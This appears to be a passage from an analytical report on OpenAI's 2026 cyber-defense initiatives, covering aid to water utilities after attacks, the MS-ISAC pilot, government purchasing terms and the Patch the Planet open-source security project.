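The Minnesota figure comes from an NBC News report summarized by the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University. CISA's figure was the first federal count. It counted "systems," although the title of SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) uses "utilities." One utility can have several exposed systems, such as a controller at each pumping station, so the number of utilities may be lower. CISA also counted every system that attackers targeted, whether or not they disrupted it. It released no locations, according to SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*, so its count can't confirm or correct the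 figure of 12 states. On the official evidence, attackers targeted more than 100 exposed systems in July, and utilities in at least seven states reported incidents. The actual number of states is probably 12 or more.

Officials suspected Iran-backed hackers of the July attacks, according to sources cited in CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*. On April 7, the EPA (2026) and three other agencies had warned that Iranian-affiliated hackers were disrupting equipment of this kind at water systems. The agencies updated that warning on July 22, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. Musheno (2026), in *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called the attacks Iranian without qualification and described them as months in the making. But the FBI, the EPA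 and CISA named no culprit in their July 30 notices. ClearanceJobs' *FBI Warns of Cyber Attacks on U.S. Water Systems* (2026) found that the attacks closely matched earlier Iranian-affiliated campaigns but cautioned that China, Russia and criminal groups could have done the same.

It is also uncertain whether the attackers used AI. Axios' *OpenAI convening security leaders ahead of cyber announcement* (2026) called the attacks "seemingly AI-assisted," but the agencies did not mention AI in the July 30 notices. They did mention it in a separate warning about Siemens controllers, covered in Wastewater Digest's *Federal agencies warn of active cyber threat to Siemens PLCs*, but the FBI had seen the July activity only on controllers made by Rockwell Automation.

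The attackers may not have needed AI. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Warns Water Utilities*, called the pattern behind the attacks surprisingly simple because most of the affected systems were controllers that anyone could reach over the internet. The agencies gave equally basic advice, telling utilities to disconnect the controllers from the public internet, set strong passwords, limit who can connect, keep clean backups and practice running the plant by hand. The July attacks are therefore strong evidence that water systems are exposed, but they do little to support Brockman's argument that AI is about to give attackers new powers.

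### The $1 million emergency offer

After the attacks, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities free API credits, access to Daybreak and technical assistance. The credits were limited to $1 million, apparently for all recipients together, which would be a thousandth of the $1 billion pledge. If 100 systems had shared the credits equally, each would have received $10,000, enough for 5 to 20 thorough reviews of a 100,000-line program at the token prices assumed earlier. The amount of credit was therefore probably not the main constraint.

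OpenAI wrote that teams used the support to review code and system configurations, validate findings, develop patches and confirm that the fixes worked, all while the water systems stayed in operation. If this is accurate, the teams went from finding flaws to verifying fixes under much harder conditions than OpenAI faced in its own offices.

OpenAI did not name any of the utilities that took part or say how many there were, how much of the $1 million they used or how many flaws they fixed. No utility appears to have publicly confirmed OpenAI's account, but this is weak evidence against OpenAI, since a utility that has just been attacked has good reason not to discuss its weaknesses or defenses. A state agency could still publish combined figures for its utilities without exposing any one of them.

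OpenAI also did not say what kind of systems the teams repaired. A patch to a customer website is a very different achievement from a change to the controls of a treatment plant. The federal notices suggest some tasks between these extremes where a model could be useful:

- At least one organization found unauthorized changes to its controllers' programs at several sites. The FBI and EPA advised utilities to compare the running programs with known good copies. A model could help explain the differences to an operator who did not write the program.
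- CISA warned that operators, suppliers or contractors may have installed cellular modems that nobody documented. An agent could compare the utility's mobile phone bills with its equipment list and flag any lines that staff don't recognize. Someone would then have to drive out and find the modem.
- Utilities need firewall rules that let only expected devices reach a controller. A model could check the existing rules against a list of those devices and draft corrections for an engineer to approve.

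### Meetings with water and power companies

OpenAI's second meeting for utilities drew participants from 40 states and the District of Columbia. It was separate from the summit where Brockman announced the pledge, and Axios described the summit's guests as security leaders from large organizations. The Next Web wrote that the MS-ISAC pilot would train defenders in more than 40 states, but OpenAI's figure of 40 was for the utility meeting, and the company has not said how many states the pilot covers.

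The attendance figures show that OpenAI can get the attention of utilities across most of the country, but they provide little information about small ones. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), a CyberScoop opinion article by three policy experts, reports that about 450 large and 4,500 medium-sized water systems serve most of the population, while another 45,000 or so serve 3,300 people or fewer each. The utilities at the meeting accounted for more than half of the US population, but big-city water departments and large electric companies could reach that share without any small system attending. OpenAI has not published a list of participants or said how many of them went on to apply for Daybreak, receive credits or fix anything.

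OpenAI has also talked to power companies about the risks that advanced AI poses to the grid and presented Daybreak as a possible defense, according to the news aggregator Zero Live News. Rate regulation is an obstacle, according to the same report, because state regulators often limit how much of its technology spending a power company can recover from customers through its rates. If the regulator rejects the cost of a security tool, the company's owners have to pay for it. Free credits would avoid this problem for six months, but a company that wanted to continue at the commercial price would then have to ask the regulator to approve the cost.

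Smaller electric utilities have other sources of help. S&P Global reported that a June 2 executive order directed federal agencies to make it easier for local utilities, rural hospitals and community banks to get AI-based security tools. The order also set up a central channel for infrastructure operators, the government and the leading AI companies to work on patching vulnerabilities. The American Public Power Association, which represents local utilities, started its own program to assess its members' security, including that of their physical equipment. OpenAI has not announced an emergency offer for electric utilities like the one it made to water systems.

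### Equipment that has to keep running

Operational technology is the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps and switches. It used to be fairly isolated, but utilities have increasingly connected it to devices on the internet, often so that staff can check a remote site without driving there. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, warned in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) that these connections were making attackers more capable of harming water systems. It gave this testimony in May, two months before the attacks.

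Patching this equipment is harder than patching a website. If an update to a billing page fails, the utility restores the old version and some customers pay a day late. An update to a pump controller may require a restart, which may stop the pump. The utility has to wait for low demand, prepare a backup and send someone to the site in case the controller does not come back on. These systems are among the slowest to repair, but their need for repairs is also the most urgent. *You Can't Patch a Running Plant* (Solsona Zea, Moreno González and Stockinger, 2026) agrees with security experts who compare the arrival of powerful AI models to the Y2K problem, which threatened many systems at once and had a hard deadline. The paper considers the deadline even more pressing for operational technology.

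Faster discovery of flaws could make the queue longer. Idaho National Laboratory's *GRAINS Workshop 2026 Guiding Questions* (2026) contrasts traditional rules for operational technology, which assumed about one update a year, with a situation in which three might arrive in a week, a rate of more than 150 a year. The laboratory offered these numbers to prompt discussion, not as measurements, but an increase in updates is plausible. It also raises the possibility of shortening certification, the process of approving a change for use, from months to days. Without a similar reduction in approval time, a model that drafts a patch in an afternoon would save only a small part of the total time.

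Often the utility cannot make the patch itself, because the manufacturer owns the controller's software and stops issuing security updates once it retires a product. The FBI and EPA recommend keeping a 12-month forecast of equipment that is about to lose support, so that staff can plan replacements before they become urgent. Daybreak could help a utility prepare this forecast.

Outside contractors are another difficulty because one contractor's mistake can appear at many utilities. The FBI and EPA found similar network setups, provided by third parties, at several victims of the July attacks. A contractor that corrects its standard setup can also protect dozens of small customers who would never have found the flaw themselves, so helping contractors do this may be one of the most efficient uses of help in the sector. To use Daybreak for its customers, though, a contractor would have to go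 through OpenAI's partner program.

Using AI close to the controls also carries risks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, written jointly by security agencies in several countries, advises operators to understand the particular risks of AI, educate their staff about them and assess whether there is a good business case before using it in these environments. Idaho National Laboratory similarly asks operators whether they could detect a failing AI system in real time and isolate or remove it. A utility can have a model examine copies of its code, settings and records away from the live plant, but letting an agent check a fix on running equipment would require much more caution.

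### Staff as the bottleneck

Small water systems generally have few people who could do any of this work. According to a CyberScoop article, many of the 45,000 smallest systems lack the funding, staff and expertise for effective security, and about 80% of US water systems lack even basic cyber hygiene. CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* puts the number of public water systems at 152,000, a total that includes places such as schools and campgrounds with their own water supply.

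Because of this shortage, The Next Web objects that a rural water authority with a better scanner "still has the same two engineers." It cites Mythos, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, which found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in a month, faster than anyone could patch them.

As a rough calculation, suppose a scan of the authority's software produces 200 findings and an engineer needs an hour to check each one. The two engineers would spend a combined 200 hours checking before they fixed anything. If Daybreak's agents did the checking instead and reproduced 19.5% of the findings, the same share as in OpenAI's review of its own systems, the engineers would receive 39 confirmed flaws. If each took four hours to review, schedule, install and test, the work would take 156 hours, or about two weeks full-time for both engineers. That is much less than checking and fixing everything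 by hand, but someone would still have to treat the water during those two weeks. The estimate is also optimistic, because it assumes that the authority has the source code and a safe place to test it.

So the objection holds for the final steps but less so for the earlier ones, where tools that remove duplicates, discard mistakes and draft a fix save staff time. This matters more when staff are scarcer.

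OpenAI concedes that access to its tools is only useful if defenders "have the training and support to use them effectively." It plans to add guided training and hands-on assistance, starting with the MS-ISAC pilot, and to design its tools to prepare tested fixes instead of only listing problems. This approach is fairly convincing for software that the utility controls, such as its website, its office network settings and any programs its staff have written. An engineer can approve a small, clearly explained change that has passed a test much faster than they could write it.

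It is less convincing for the plant itself. A tested fix still needs a qualified reviewer, and OpenAI says its own design produces fixes "for review." Training makes the two engineers more capable but takes some of their time. Hands-on assistance addresses the shortage most directly because it brings in extra people. However, OpenAI has not said how many specialists it will provide, how many hours each utility can expect or whether any of them know industrial equipment. A web security expert who has never worked in a treatment plant would need an operator beside them for most decisions.

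A voluntary program also tends to attract utilities that already have someone thinking about security, because someone has to notice the offer and apply. The federal government could reach the others through regulation, but the EPA has little authority to do so. In 2023, it tried to strengthen cybersecurity through existing rules, then withdrew the attempt after opposition and legal challenges from the water sector. Jones (2026) reported in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* that support for minimum standards and more funding grew after the July attacks. A Senate bill would require tiered standards and provide $600 million a year for water cybersecurity. By comparison, OpenAI's $1 billion covers many sectors for six months.

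### Project Watershed 250 and the Water Watch Center

Two other programs that started around the same time as the pledge give water utilities more direct access to people. Project Watershed 250 is a joint pilot of the White House and Texas. The Water Watch Center is a partnership between the National Rural Water Association, which represents small water systems, and DEF CON Franklin, a group of volunteer hackers.

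| | OpenAI's emergency offer | Project Watershed 250 | Water Watch Center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it serves | States and utilities affected by the July attacks | Water utilities in Texas | Rural water utilities |
| Main help | API credits, Daybreak access, technical assistance | AI tools, authorized attack exercises, private-sector experts | Intrusion detection and advice from security firms |
| Cost to the utility | None | None | None |
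| Period | After the July attacks; no end date published | Six months | Since August 2026 |
| Known reach | Not published | Not published | More than 100 systems had made contact by November |

Watershed 250 is the closer of the two to Daybreak. *Project Watershed 250 Tests Texas Water Cyber Defenses* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a combination of free AI tools, private-sector expertise and red teaming, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find weak points. Concentrating on one state could help the experts learn which problems recur across plants and contractors. But the project has the same six-month timeframe as the pledge, and the CyberScoop article calls it well intentioned but argues that it leaves the underlying causes in place. A utility that had no security staff before the pilot will probably still have none after the experts leave.

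The Water Watch Center instead pays technology and security firms to watch for intruders on behalf of rural utilities and advise them on their defenses, according to *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* (Geller, 2026). This suits the smallest systems because they don't need an employee who can interpret alerts. An outside analyst does that and can call the plant when something looks wrong. Monitoring also helps when a flaw has no patch, but it doesn't remove the flaw, and it may miss an attack through an undocumented modem that the monitoring firm can't see.

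The center has the best public record of demand among the three, though its numbers are small. Teale (2026) reported in *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* that more than 100 systems contacted the center between August and late November. Even if all were small and all received help, they would make up about 0.2% of the 45,000 systems that serve 3,300 people or fewer. Paying analysts to help tens of thousands of plants would be expensive. An AI company can add users at little cost, but it can't make up for missing staff the way an analyst can.

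OpenAI mentioned neither program when it announced the pledge, and its participation in either is unconfirmed. Cybersecurity Dive's article on the pledge discussed Watershed 250 but did not report that OpenAI was involved. A connection would make sense. If the firms that monitor rural utilities used Daybreak through OpenAI's partner program, their analysts might each be able to handle more plants, and the plants' engineers would not have to learn another tool.

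## State and local governments: the MS-ISAC pilot and the federal purchasing agreement

Besides applying for credits, public bodies can get Daybreak on special terms in two ways. In a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), OpenAI has promised to train a first group of state and local defenders and help them use its tools. It also sells its products at a discount to governments at every level through an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA). The agreement is open to far more governments than the pilot, but it offers each of them less help.

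### MS-ISAC after the federal cuts

MS-ISAC is a network through which US state, local, tribal and territorial governments share information about cyberattacks and get help responding to them. If criminals lock a school district's files and demand a ransom, for example, MS-ISAC can help the district respond and tell other members what to look for before the same group attacks them. It serves thousands of public organizations, including utilities, public hospitals, schools and police departments. Its parent organization, the Center for Internet Security (CIS), also publishes widely used security standards.

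The federal government used to help pay for MS-ISAC. In 2025 CISA ended its cooperative agreement with CIS and began offering grants, free tools and direct assistance instead, according to StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026). CIS warned that the cuts would make state and local governments vulnerable to attacks from foreign adversaries. CIS had an interest in keeping the money, but its concern is plausible because counties need staff to apply for grants and run the free tools.

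The grants are uncertain too. The National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO) has made restoring the federal cybersecurity grant program for state and local governments its top congressional priority, according to StateScoop's *States confront growing cyber gaps as critical infrastructure threats rise, report finds* (2026).

The loss of federal money probably makes a partner like OpenAI more valuable to CIS. OpenAI gets an introduction to thousands of public bodies that it would struggle to reach individually. Neither organization has said whether OpenAI is paying CIS to take part in the pilot.

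### Local security staff

Local governments are "among the most targeted and least resourced organizations in the country," Brian Calkin, the chief technology and innovation officer at CIS, told Cybersecurity Dive. In a 2024 survey, 80% of respondents reported fewer than five dedicated security employees. Tyler Scarlotta, who manages member programs at CIS, told StateScoop that a city or county office may have only one IT or security employee, who is busy with daily tasks and has little time to formalize security practices. The survey predates the end of the CISA agreement, so it can't show whether the cuts made staffing worse.

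Researchers found that 46% of state governments met a benchmark for mature security practices, compared with 35% of local governments. They attributed the gap partly to the states' larger technology budgets.

But many states don't pass this money on. NASCIO and the contractor General Dynamics Information Technology surveyed state chief information officers and published the results on September 9, 2026. They found that 65% of the officers' budgets included money to protect critical infrastructure run by state executive agencies, but only 31% funded local governments and special districts, which are local bodies that provide a particular service such as water. No money was dedicated to infrastructure security in 22% of the budgets. The percentages don't reflect the amounts budgeted, so a state that gives its counties a token sum counts the same as one that pays for a full security team. Yet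 73% of the officers said that protecting infrastructure was part of their "whole-of-state" plans, in which the state helps defend local systems as well as its own.

NASCIO and General Dynamics recommend that states expand the security services they share with local governments. A state team could use Daybreak to scan the systems of dozens of small counties that would never apply to the program on their own. But OpenAI's ban on using Daybreak for outside customers could be an obstacle, because the company has not said publicly whether a county would count as a state's customer.

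### The AI Cyber Defense Pilot

The Center for Internet Security (CIS) and OpenAI announced the AI Cyber Defense Pilot on September 3, the day of the pledge. CIS (2026) said the pilot would bring together governments and critical infrastructure organizations, including MS-ISAC members, that vary in size, region and security experience. OpenAI described the initial group as public-sector and water system defenders.

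The mix of participants is sensible because a method that works for a state agency with 30 analysts may be useless in a town with one IT employee. A pilot limited to experienced teams would probably produce good results but few lessons for small governments.

The pilot will last six months, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Neither partner has published a start date. If work began on the day of the announcement, the pilot would end in early March 2027, when OpenAI also wants recipients to have used the $1 billion in credits.

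Participants get access to Daybreak, guided training and hands-on assistance. They will use OpenAI's technology to find and validate vulnerabilities, decide which matter most and coordinate the fixes.

CIS also wants the work to promote practices that match its Critical Security Controls, a prioritized list of defensive measures. Version 8.1, from 2024, has 18 controls, starting with an inventory of an organization's devices and software. CIS divides the controls into 153 safeguards and recommends the most basic 56, which it calls "essential cyber hygiene," to every organization.

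These basics overlap only partly with Daybreak's main strengths. They mostly concern everyday administration, and the safeguards for penetration testing and an organization's own application code appear only at the more advanced levels of the Controls. A model could still help with the basics, and the table gives illustrative examples because CIS and OpenAI have not published the pilot's exercises.

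| Basic measure | How a model could help a county | What staff would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| List all devices and software | Compare purchase records with network scans and flag gaps | Track down the machines nobody recognizes |
| Use secure settings | Check current settings against recommended ones and draft corrections | Approve the changes and choose a time for them |
| Close unused accounts | Compare logins with the payroll | Confirm who has left |
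| Install updates | Pick out the updates that affect the county's software | Test and install them |
| Keep backups | Draft a recovery plan | Restore a backup to prove that it works |

Updates may be the most urgent item. In *AI is supercharging vulnerability discovery*, Quinlan (2026) reported figures from Randy Rose, who leads security operations and intelligence at CIS. Software makers and researchers disclosed about 4,274 vulnerabilities in October 2025 and 17,060 in October 2026. Rose said the number rose because more people were looking for flaws with better AI tools, not because software had suddenly become worse. He estimated that about 90% of the disclosed vulnerabilities are not practically exploitable, which would still leave about 1,700 from October 2026 alone.

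Most of the flaws that affect state and local governments are in commercial and open-source products, according to Rose. A county usually can't write patches for these products itself, but it has to track, test and install each one. An AI tool that finds new flaws in the county's own code adds to this work, at least at first, while one that picks out the dozen disclosures that matter for the county's equipment reduces it. The pilot covers both uses, but a town with one IT employee would probably benefit more from help picking out the relevant disclosures.

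Faster patching also means more downtime. CIS told governments to treat outages as a "new normal," and Rose advised them to plan other ways of communicating. A Microsoft outage that month had cut many public bodies off from email, although the cause was an administration problem, not an attack.

Rose also argued that a relatively small set of controls can remove a significant amount of risk, even when there are many vulnerabilities. If he is right, pilot participants could become much safer by following fairly ordinary advice, and the improvement might come more from the Controls than from Daybreak. To separate the two effects, CIS would have to compare participants with similar governments that adopt the Controls without OpenAI's models. It has not announced such a comparison.

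### What the partners have not disclosed

The partners promise to publish implementation guidance, lessons and recommendations for other governments. OpenAI wants a repeatable approach that could eventually benefit the wider MS-ISAC community. Most counties won't be in the first group, so the guidance will matter more to them than the pilot.

Neither CIS nor OpenAI appears to have published results or guidance by early December. This is not a sign of failure, since a six-month pilot announced in September could be only about half finished. But several basic facts about its design are also missing:

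- **Number of participants.** Help Net Security pointed out that OpenAI had not given the size of the initial group. The 40 states in some press coverage belong to the utility meeting.
- **Selection.** It is unclear whether governments can apply for a place or whether CIS and OpenAI invite them.
- **Curriculum.** The partners have named the goals of the training but not the lessons, or how much prior knowledge they require.
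- **Hours of support.** "Hands-on assistance" could mean a monthly video call or an engineer who works beside the county's staff for weeks.
- **Measures of success.** CIS wants to learn whether AI can help organizations detect risks faster and set better priorities, but it has announced no targets.

What the pilot measures will largely determine how much other governments can learn from it. The number of days from finding a vulnerability to verifying its fix and the staff hours each fix takes would be more informative than the number of vulnerabilities found. CIS would need to record both before participants start using Daybreak to have a baseline for comparison.

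Anthropic gave clearer terms for a similar offer to states and other government agencies in June. GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026) reported that the company offered $100,000 in credits and capped the group at 100 members, which would total $10 million if every member received the full amount. These terms let a state estimate what it would get and how much competition it would face for a place.

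### The federal purchasing agreement

Through its OneGov program, GSA negotiates with technology companies on behalf of the whole federal government. It announced a new OneGov agreement with OpenAI on September 10, 2026. The previous agreement, which GSA (2025) called a "deep discount," offered ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organizations, for $1 per agency. The table compares the two agreements, using details from GSA, OpenAI and the government technology publication MeriTalk.

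| | August 2025 agreement | September 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who can buy | Federal agencies | Federal, state, local and tribal governments |
| License fee | $1 per agency for the year | None (normally $15 per user per month) |
| Usage | 60 days of unlimited use of advanced models | 50% off, with no minimum |
| End date | September 30, 2026 | December 31, 2028 |

The new agreement gives counties a discount they did not have before, while federal agencies move from an almost free trial to paying for everything their staff use. Laura Stanton, a GSA official, called consumption-based pricing the "next logical step" after a period for agencies to try the technology.

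Governments can order directly from OpenAI, through resellers or through cloud marketplaces. According to OpenAI, each agency places and pays for its own order, so the agreement does not give counties any money. The discount applies to "eligible first-party usage." This probably means usage of OpenAI's own products, so a county that uses the same models through another company's security software might not get the discount.

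OpenAI is providing the extra support for cyber defenders, including half-price Daybreak Blue, and called it part of its "new policy." GSA's announcement did not mention Daybreak, so a county that wants the tools for security work should check that its quote includes the Blue discount.

OpenAI will also provide training, usage estimates, spending controls, webinars and an expanded Government Academy. Most of this appears to be for large audiences, so it is unlikely to replace the individual help in the MS-ISAC pilot. The spending controls could be important for a small government because, although a county can start cheaply with no license fee and no minimum, an AI agent left running over a long weekend could use up a month's budget.

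GSA may eventually have better information about public use of OpenAI's products than anyone else outside the company. Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026) reported that the agreement requires OpenAI to give the agency data on usage and savings, and includes a progress check after one year. But the data might not separate security work from other uses, and GSA has not said whether it will publish the figures.

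Some states are making their own arrangements. On December 4, OpenAI announced an agreement with California that gives state and local agencies ChatGPT Enterprise with no license fee and 50% off usage. Agencies could already get these terms under the September offer, so the main benefit may be easier purchasing. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access for California’s public servants* presented the deal as a way to reduce time spent on administrative tasks. *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California* (Constantin, 2026) noted that California's attorney general had sued OpenAI weeks earlier over the attack on Hugging Face.

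California had already agreed to a half-price deal with Anthropic in the summer, and Anthropic offers governments across the country 40% off. This eases the concern about depending on one supplier, since a county would have a discounted alternative if OpenAI raised its prices.

### What a county with 200 users would save

Suppose a county gives 200 employees ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, and their office work costs $4,000 a month in usage at standard prices, or $20 per employee. Suppose also that the IT team uses another $2,000 a month to scan the county's systems with Daybreak Blue.

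| Monthly cost | Standard price | Under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| License fee for 200 users | $3,000 | $0 |
| Office work | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| Daybreak Blue scans | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Total | $9,000 | $3,000 |

The county saves $6,000 a month, or two-thirds of its bill. Over the 27 months of the agreement, it saves $162,000 and pays $81,000. But these are savings only if the county would otherwise have paid the standard price. A county that has never used ChatGPT would take on a new expense of $3,000 a month.

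Half of the saving comes from the license fee, so the total depends heavily on how many employees have accounts. If the county bought accounts for only three IT employees who run the scans, it would save $45 a month in fees and $1,000 in usage.

The county could apply for credits to cover the remaining $1,000 a month for scans, or $6,000 over six months. The credits probably would not cover office work, because OpenAI offers them for Daybreak. They would be more useful for a first review of old software. If the county has 20 custom programs of 100,000 lines each, and a thorough review of one costs $500 to $2,000 as estimated earlier, reviewing them all would cost $10,000 to $40,000 at standard prices, or $5,000 to $20,000 with the discount. A county may find it hard to add that much to its budget mid-year, and a six-month subsidy suits a large one-time expense better than it suits routine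 scanning.

### Whether the discounts count toward the $1 billion

OpenAI has not said whether it counts the government discounts as part of the pledge. Some of the terms suggest that it doesn't. The agreement runs for 27 months, while OpenAI wants recipients to use the $1 billion within six months, and most of the discount could go to office work unrelated to security. But half-price Daybreak Blue is subsidized access to Daybreak, so OpenAI could reasonably count that part.

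Whether OpenAI counts these discounts toward its $1 billion pledge affects how much free help is left for others. If 10,000 governments each bought as many scans as the county in the example, their discounts would total $50 million from October to early March. If those discounts counted, they would make up 5% of the pledge, and the governments receiving them would have paid OpenAI another $50 million.

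It is also unclear whether governments can combine credits with the discount. If OpenAI deducts credits at the government price, $20,000 in credits would buy Blue usage that normally costs $40,000. If it deducts them at the standard price, the same credits would buy only $20,000 of usage, which a county could buy for $10,000 under the agreement.

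## Open-source maintainers: the Patch the Planet project

Anyone can read, reuse and propose changes to open-source code. Its maintainers choose which changes to accept, and they release the updates. OpenAI started Patch the Planet in June 2026 to help maintainers handle vulnerabilities that AI models find in their projects. The project is older than the $1 billion pledge, and much more information about it is public.

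### Small teams behind essential software

Open source underpins an estimated 70–90% of modern software, according to OpenAI. A water utility can depend on it without choosing it, because the companies that sell billing systems and firewalls build open-source components into their products. A flaw in one popular component can expose thousands of organizations, and one fix can protect every organization that installs it.

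The teams behind these components are often small. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard showing that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers accounted for over 90% of the code added in a year.

PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites by some estimates, has very little funding. The nonprofit PHP Foundation has one employee, 14 part-time contractors and an unpaid board, according to Открытые системы's *PHP Foundation* (2026). One volunteer manages most of the language's distribution, according to Moren's *The one guy who manages most of PHP distribution is a volunteer* (2026).

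### Why maintainers fear more reports

AI models have made it easy to report a suspected vulnerability, but a maintainer still has to check whether it is real. In June, Techzine's *OpenAI tackles open source vulnerabilities with Patch the Planet* described maintainers as "inundated with mostly useless AI-generated fixes."

The reports have since improved, at least those from the strongest models. Maintainers used to get mostly "slop" and now get high-quality reports, according to Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). But accurate reports also take up maintainers' time. In September, the PHP Foundation hired a developer short-term to help with an influx of reports, as it explained in *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* (2026). He works on problems that don't qualify as vulnerabilities but are worth fixing, partly because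 each fix prevents further reports.

Exaggerated severity ratings make the queue harder to manage. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares how Anthropic's Claude models and the maintainers rated the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Volunteers who trust the model's ratings may rush to fix flaws that could have waited.

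Anthropic launched a free scanning service for open-source projects in October. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from the service did not describe vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Some of the 19 may still have been useful bug reports. But if each report took an hour to check, a volunteer with five free hours a week would need almost seven weeks to check all 34.

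### How Patch the Planet works

OpenAI built Patch the Planet with Trail of Bits, a security firm whose engineers do much of the work. Two other security companies, HackerOne and Calif, help sort reports, handle disclosure and run further searches. Each engagement starts with a conversation about what the maintainers need, which parts of the code past reviewers neglected, and how the maintainers want to receive reports. A Trail of Bits engineer then spends a full week on the maintainers' project.

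The engineers set goals for the models and refine the prompts. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes several ways of searching:

- In fuzzing, a program feeds the software huge numbers of unusual inputs and watches for crashes. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a complete fuzzing setup for zlib, a compression library, in less than a day. Trail of Bits estimated that one of its experts would have needed two to three weeks.
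- In variant analysis, models extract the pattern behind an old, published vulnerability and look for similar mistakes elsewhere. Other agents then judge the candidates and discard duplicates.
- In differential testing, the engineers give the same input to several programs that follow the same standard. If one program accepts a security certificate and another rejects it, at least one of them may have a bug.
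- Models also write tests from a project's specification, which can reveal where the code doesn't do what its documentation promises.

Engineers then try to reproduce each suspected flaw, compare it with the project's documentation and threat model, remove duplicates and reassess its severity. OpenAI wrote that Trail of Bits manually reviewed every security issue before submitting it. This review is the main difference from the reports that maintainers complain about. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) found that models rate everything as critical unless they get explicit guidance, and that a project's own security documentation, when good, sharply reduced false positives. Maintainers can therefore save time by writing down what counts as a vulnerability, even if they don't join Patch the Planet.

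The engineers write and test a patch for each confirmed flaw, then submit it in the form the maintainers prefer. The maintainers can accept it, change it or write their own. The team behind aiohttp, a Python networking library, wrote its own fixes for eight privately reported issues and merged them all within hours. Maintainers also decide how and when to disclose a flaw.

Participating projects receive six months of ChatGPT Pro, API credits and conditional access to Codex Security. They can also keep the tests and sorting tools after the engineer's week ends, which matters because reports will keep coming.

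### The PHP flaws and a failed secret

The project's most important known case is also a test of coordinated disclosure, in which researchers report a flaw privately and withhold the details until users can install a fix. In August, Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP. According to an October post from OpenAI, also titled *Patch the Planet*, the security company Wiz independently found the same flaw and a second one. The flaws could let attackers run their own code on other people's websites.

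PHP's maintainers led the repair, while OpenAI, Wiz, Cloudflare and others helped with research and prepared protections. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that the fix changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. The group kept the flaws secret for about ten weeks, but information about them leaked just before the release on October 21. First, the flaws' identification numbers appeared on forums. Then Calif accidentally published a video of its working exploit. Finally, the software company Chainguard published packages that contained the fix. An attacker could compare these packages with the old version to locate the flaws.

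Companies had to patch quickly, and many sites went offline as a precaution, as Krazit reported in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (2026). Some European government sites were among those that shut down temporarily. A county with a PHP payment site would also have had to choose between updating immediately and closing the site.

The case supports OpenAI's argument for acting early. Two teams found the flaws independently, and Calif used a publicly available model, so an attacker might have found them too. But much work remained after discovery, even with help from some of the industry's best-equipped companies, and the PHP Foundation could hardly run several such operations at once.

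### The $17 million and the $1 billion

OpenAI lists $17 million in API credits and direct support for open-source security, which covers work with Trail of Bits, Calif and the wider maintainer community. Its page already listed this amount in August, before the $1 billion pledge. The amount was still $17 million in November, although the number of projects had grown by more than half.

OpenAI has not said whether the $17 million counts toward the $1 billion pledge, how the $17 million is divided between credits and direct support, or whether it will use the pledge to expand Patch the Planet. Maintainers apply for Patch the Planet on Trail of Bits' website, separately from any application for Daybreak credits.

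Direct support is probably worth more to a small project than the same amount in credits, because it can pay for an engineer to check findings and write patches.

### Results so far

OpenAI's page showed 65 projects in November, up from 41 in August. Trail of Bits has slightly higher figures on its own tracker.

| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, November | Trail of Bits, latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 41 | 65 | 72 |
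| Issues identified | 858 | 1,885 | 2,055 |
| Patches produced | 263 | 661 | 679 |
| Patches accepted | 143 | 458 | 472 |
| Accepted share of patches | 54% | 69% | 70% |
| Accepted patches relative to issues | 17% | 24% | 23% |

By November, maintainers had accepted about 69% of the 679 patches on Trail of Bits' tracker, and the other 207 were still open. Accepted and open patches make up the whole total, so either maintainers have not refused any or the tracker leaves refused patches out. The acceptance rate was 54% in August, and it may have risen because maintainers had more time to review.

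The number of accepted patches tripled between August and November while the number of issues roughly doubled, but the gap between the two grew from 715 to 1,427. Even with professional engineers writing patches, the project finds problems faster than it gets fixes accepted. Trail of Bits lists 1,376 issues as awaiting a patch.

The 24% figure is only a rough guide to how many vulnerabilities the project has fixed. Trail of Bits calls the issues "potential bugs" and includes reports that maintainers or engineers closed during sorting, so some may be duplicates or mistakes. Two entries for Scapy, a network analysis tool, are titled "Short TACACS continuation closes TCPSession capture" and "Short TACACS continuation closes TCPSession." They could be one bug reported twice, or the same mistake in two parts of the code. Many of the listed issues come from Scapy and vLLM, a program for running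 AI models, so the totals are a poor measure of a typical project.

In the first week, Trail of Bits submitted 64 patches to 19 projects, and maintainers merged 37. Some of the merged patches made useful changes other than security fixes, such as adding tests, new features or clearer messages. One patch can also fix several issues, so patches can't be matched one-to-one with vulnerabilities. Because many findings are still secret, outsiders can check only part of the record, as Morris noted in *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Focus on Software Remediation*.

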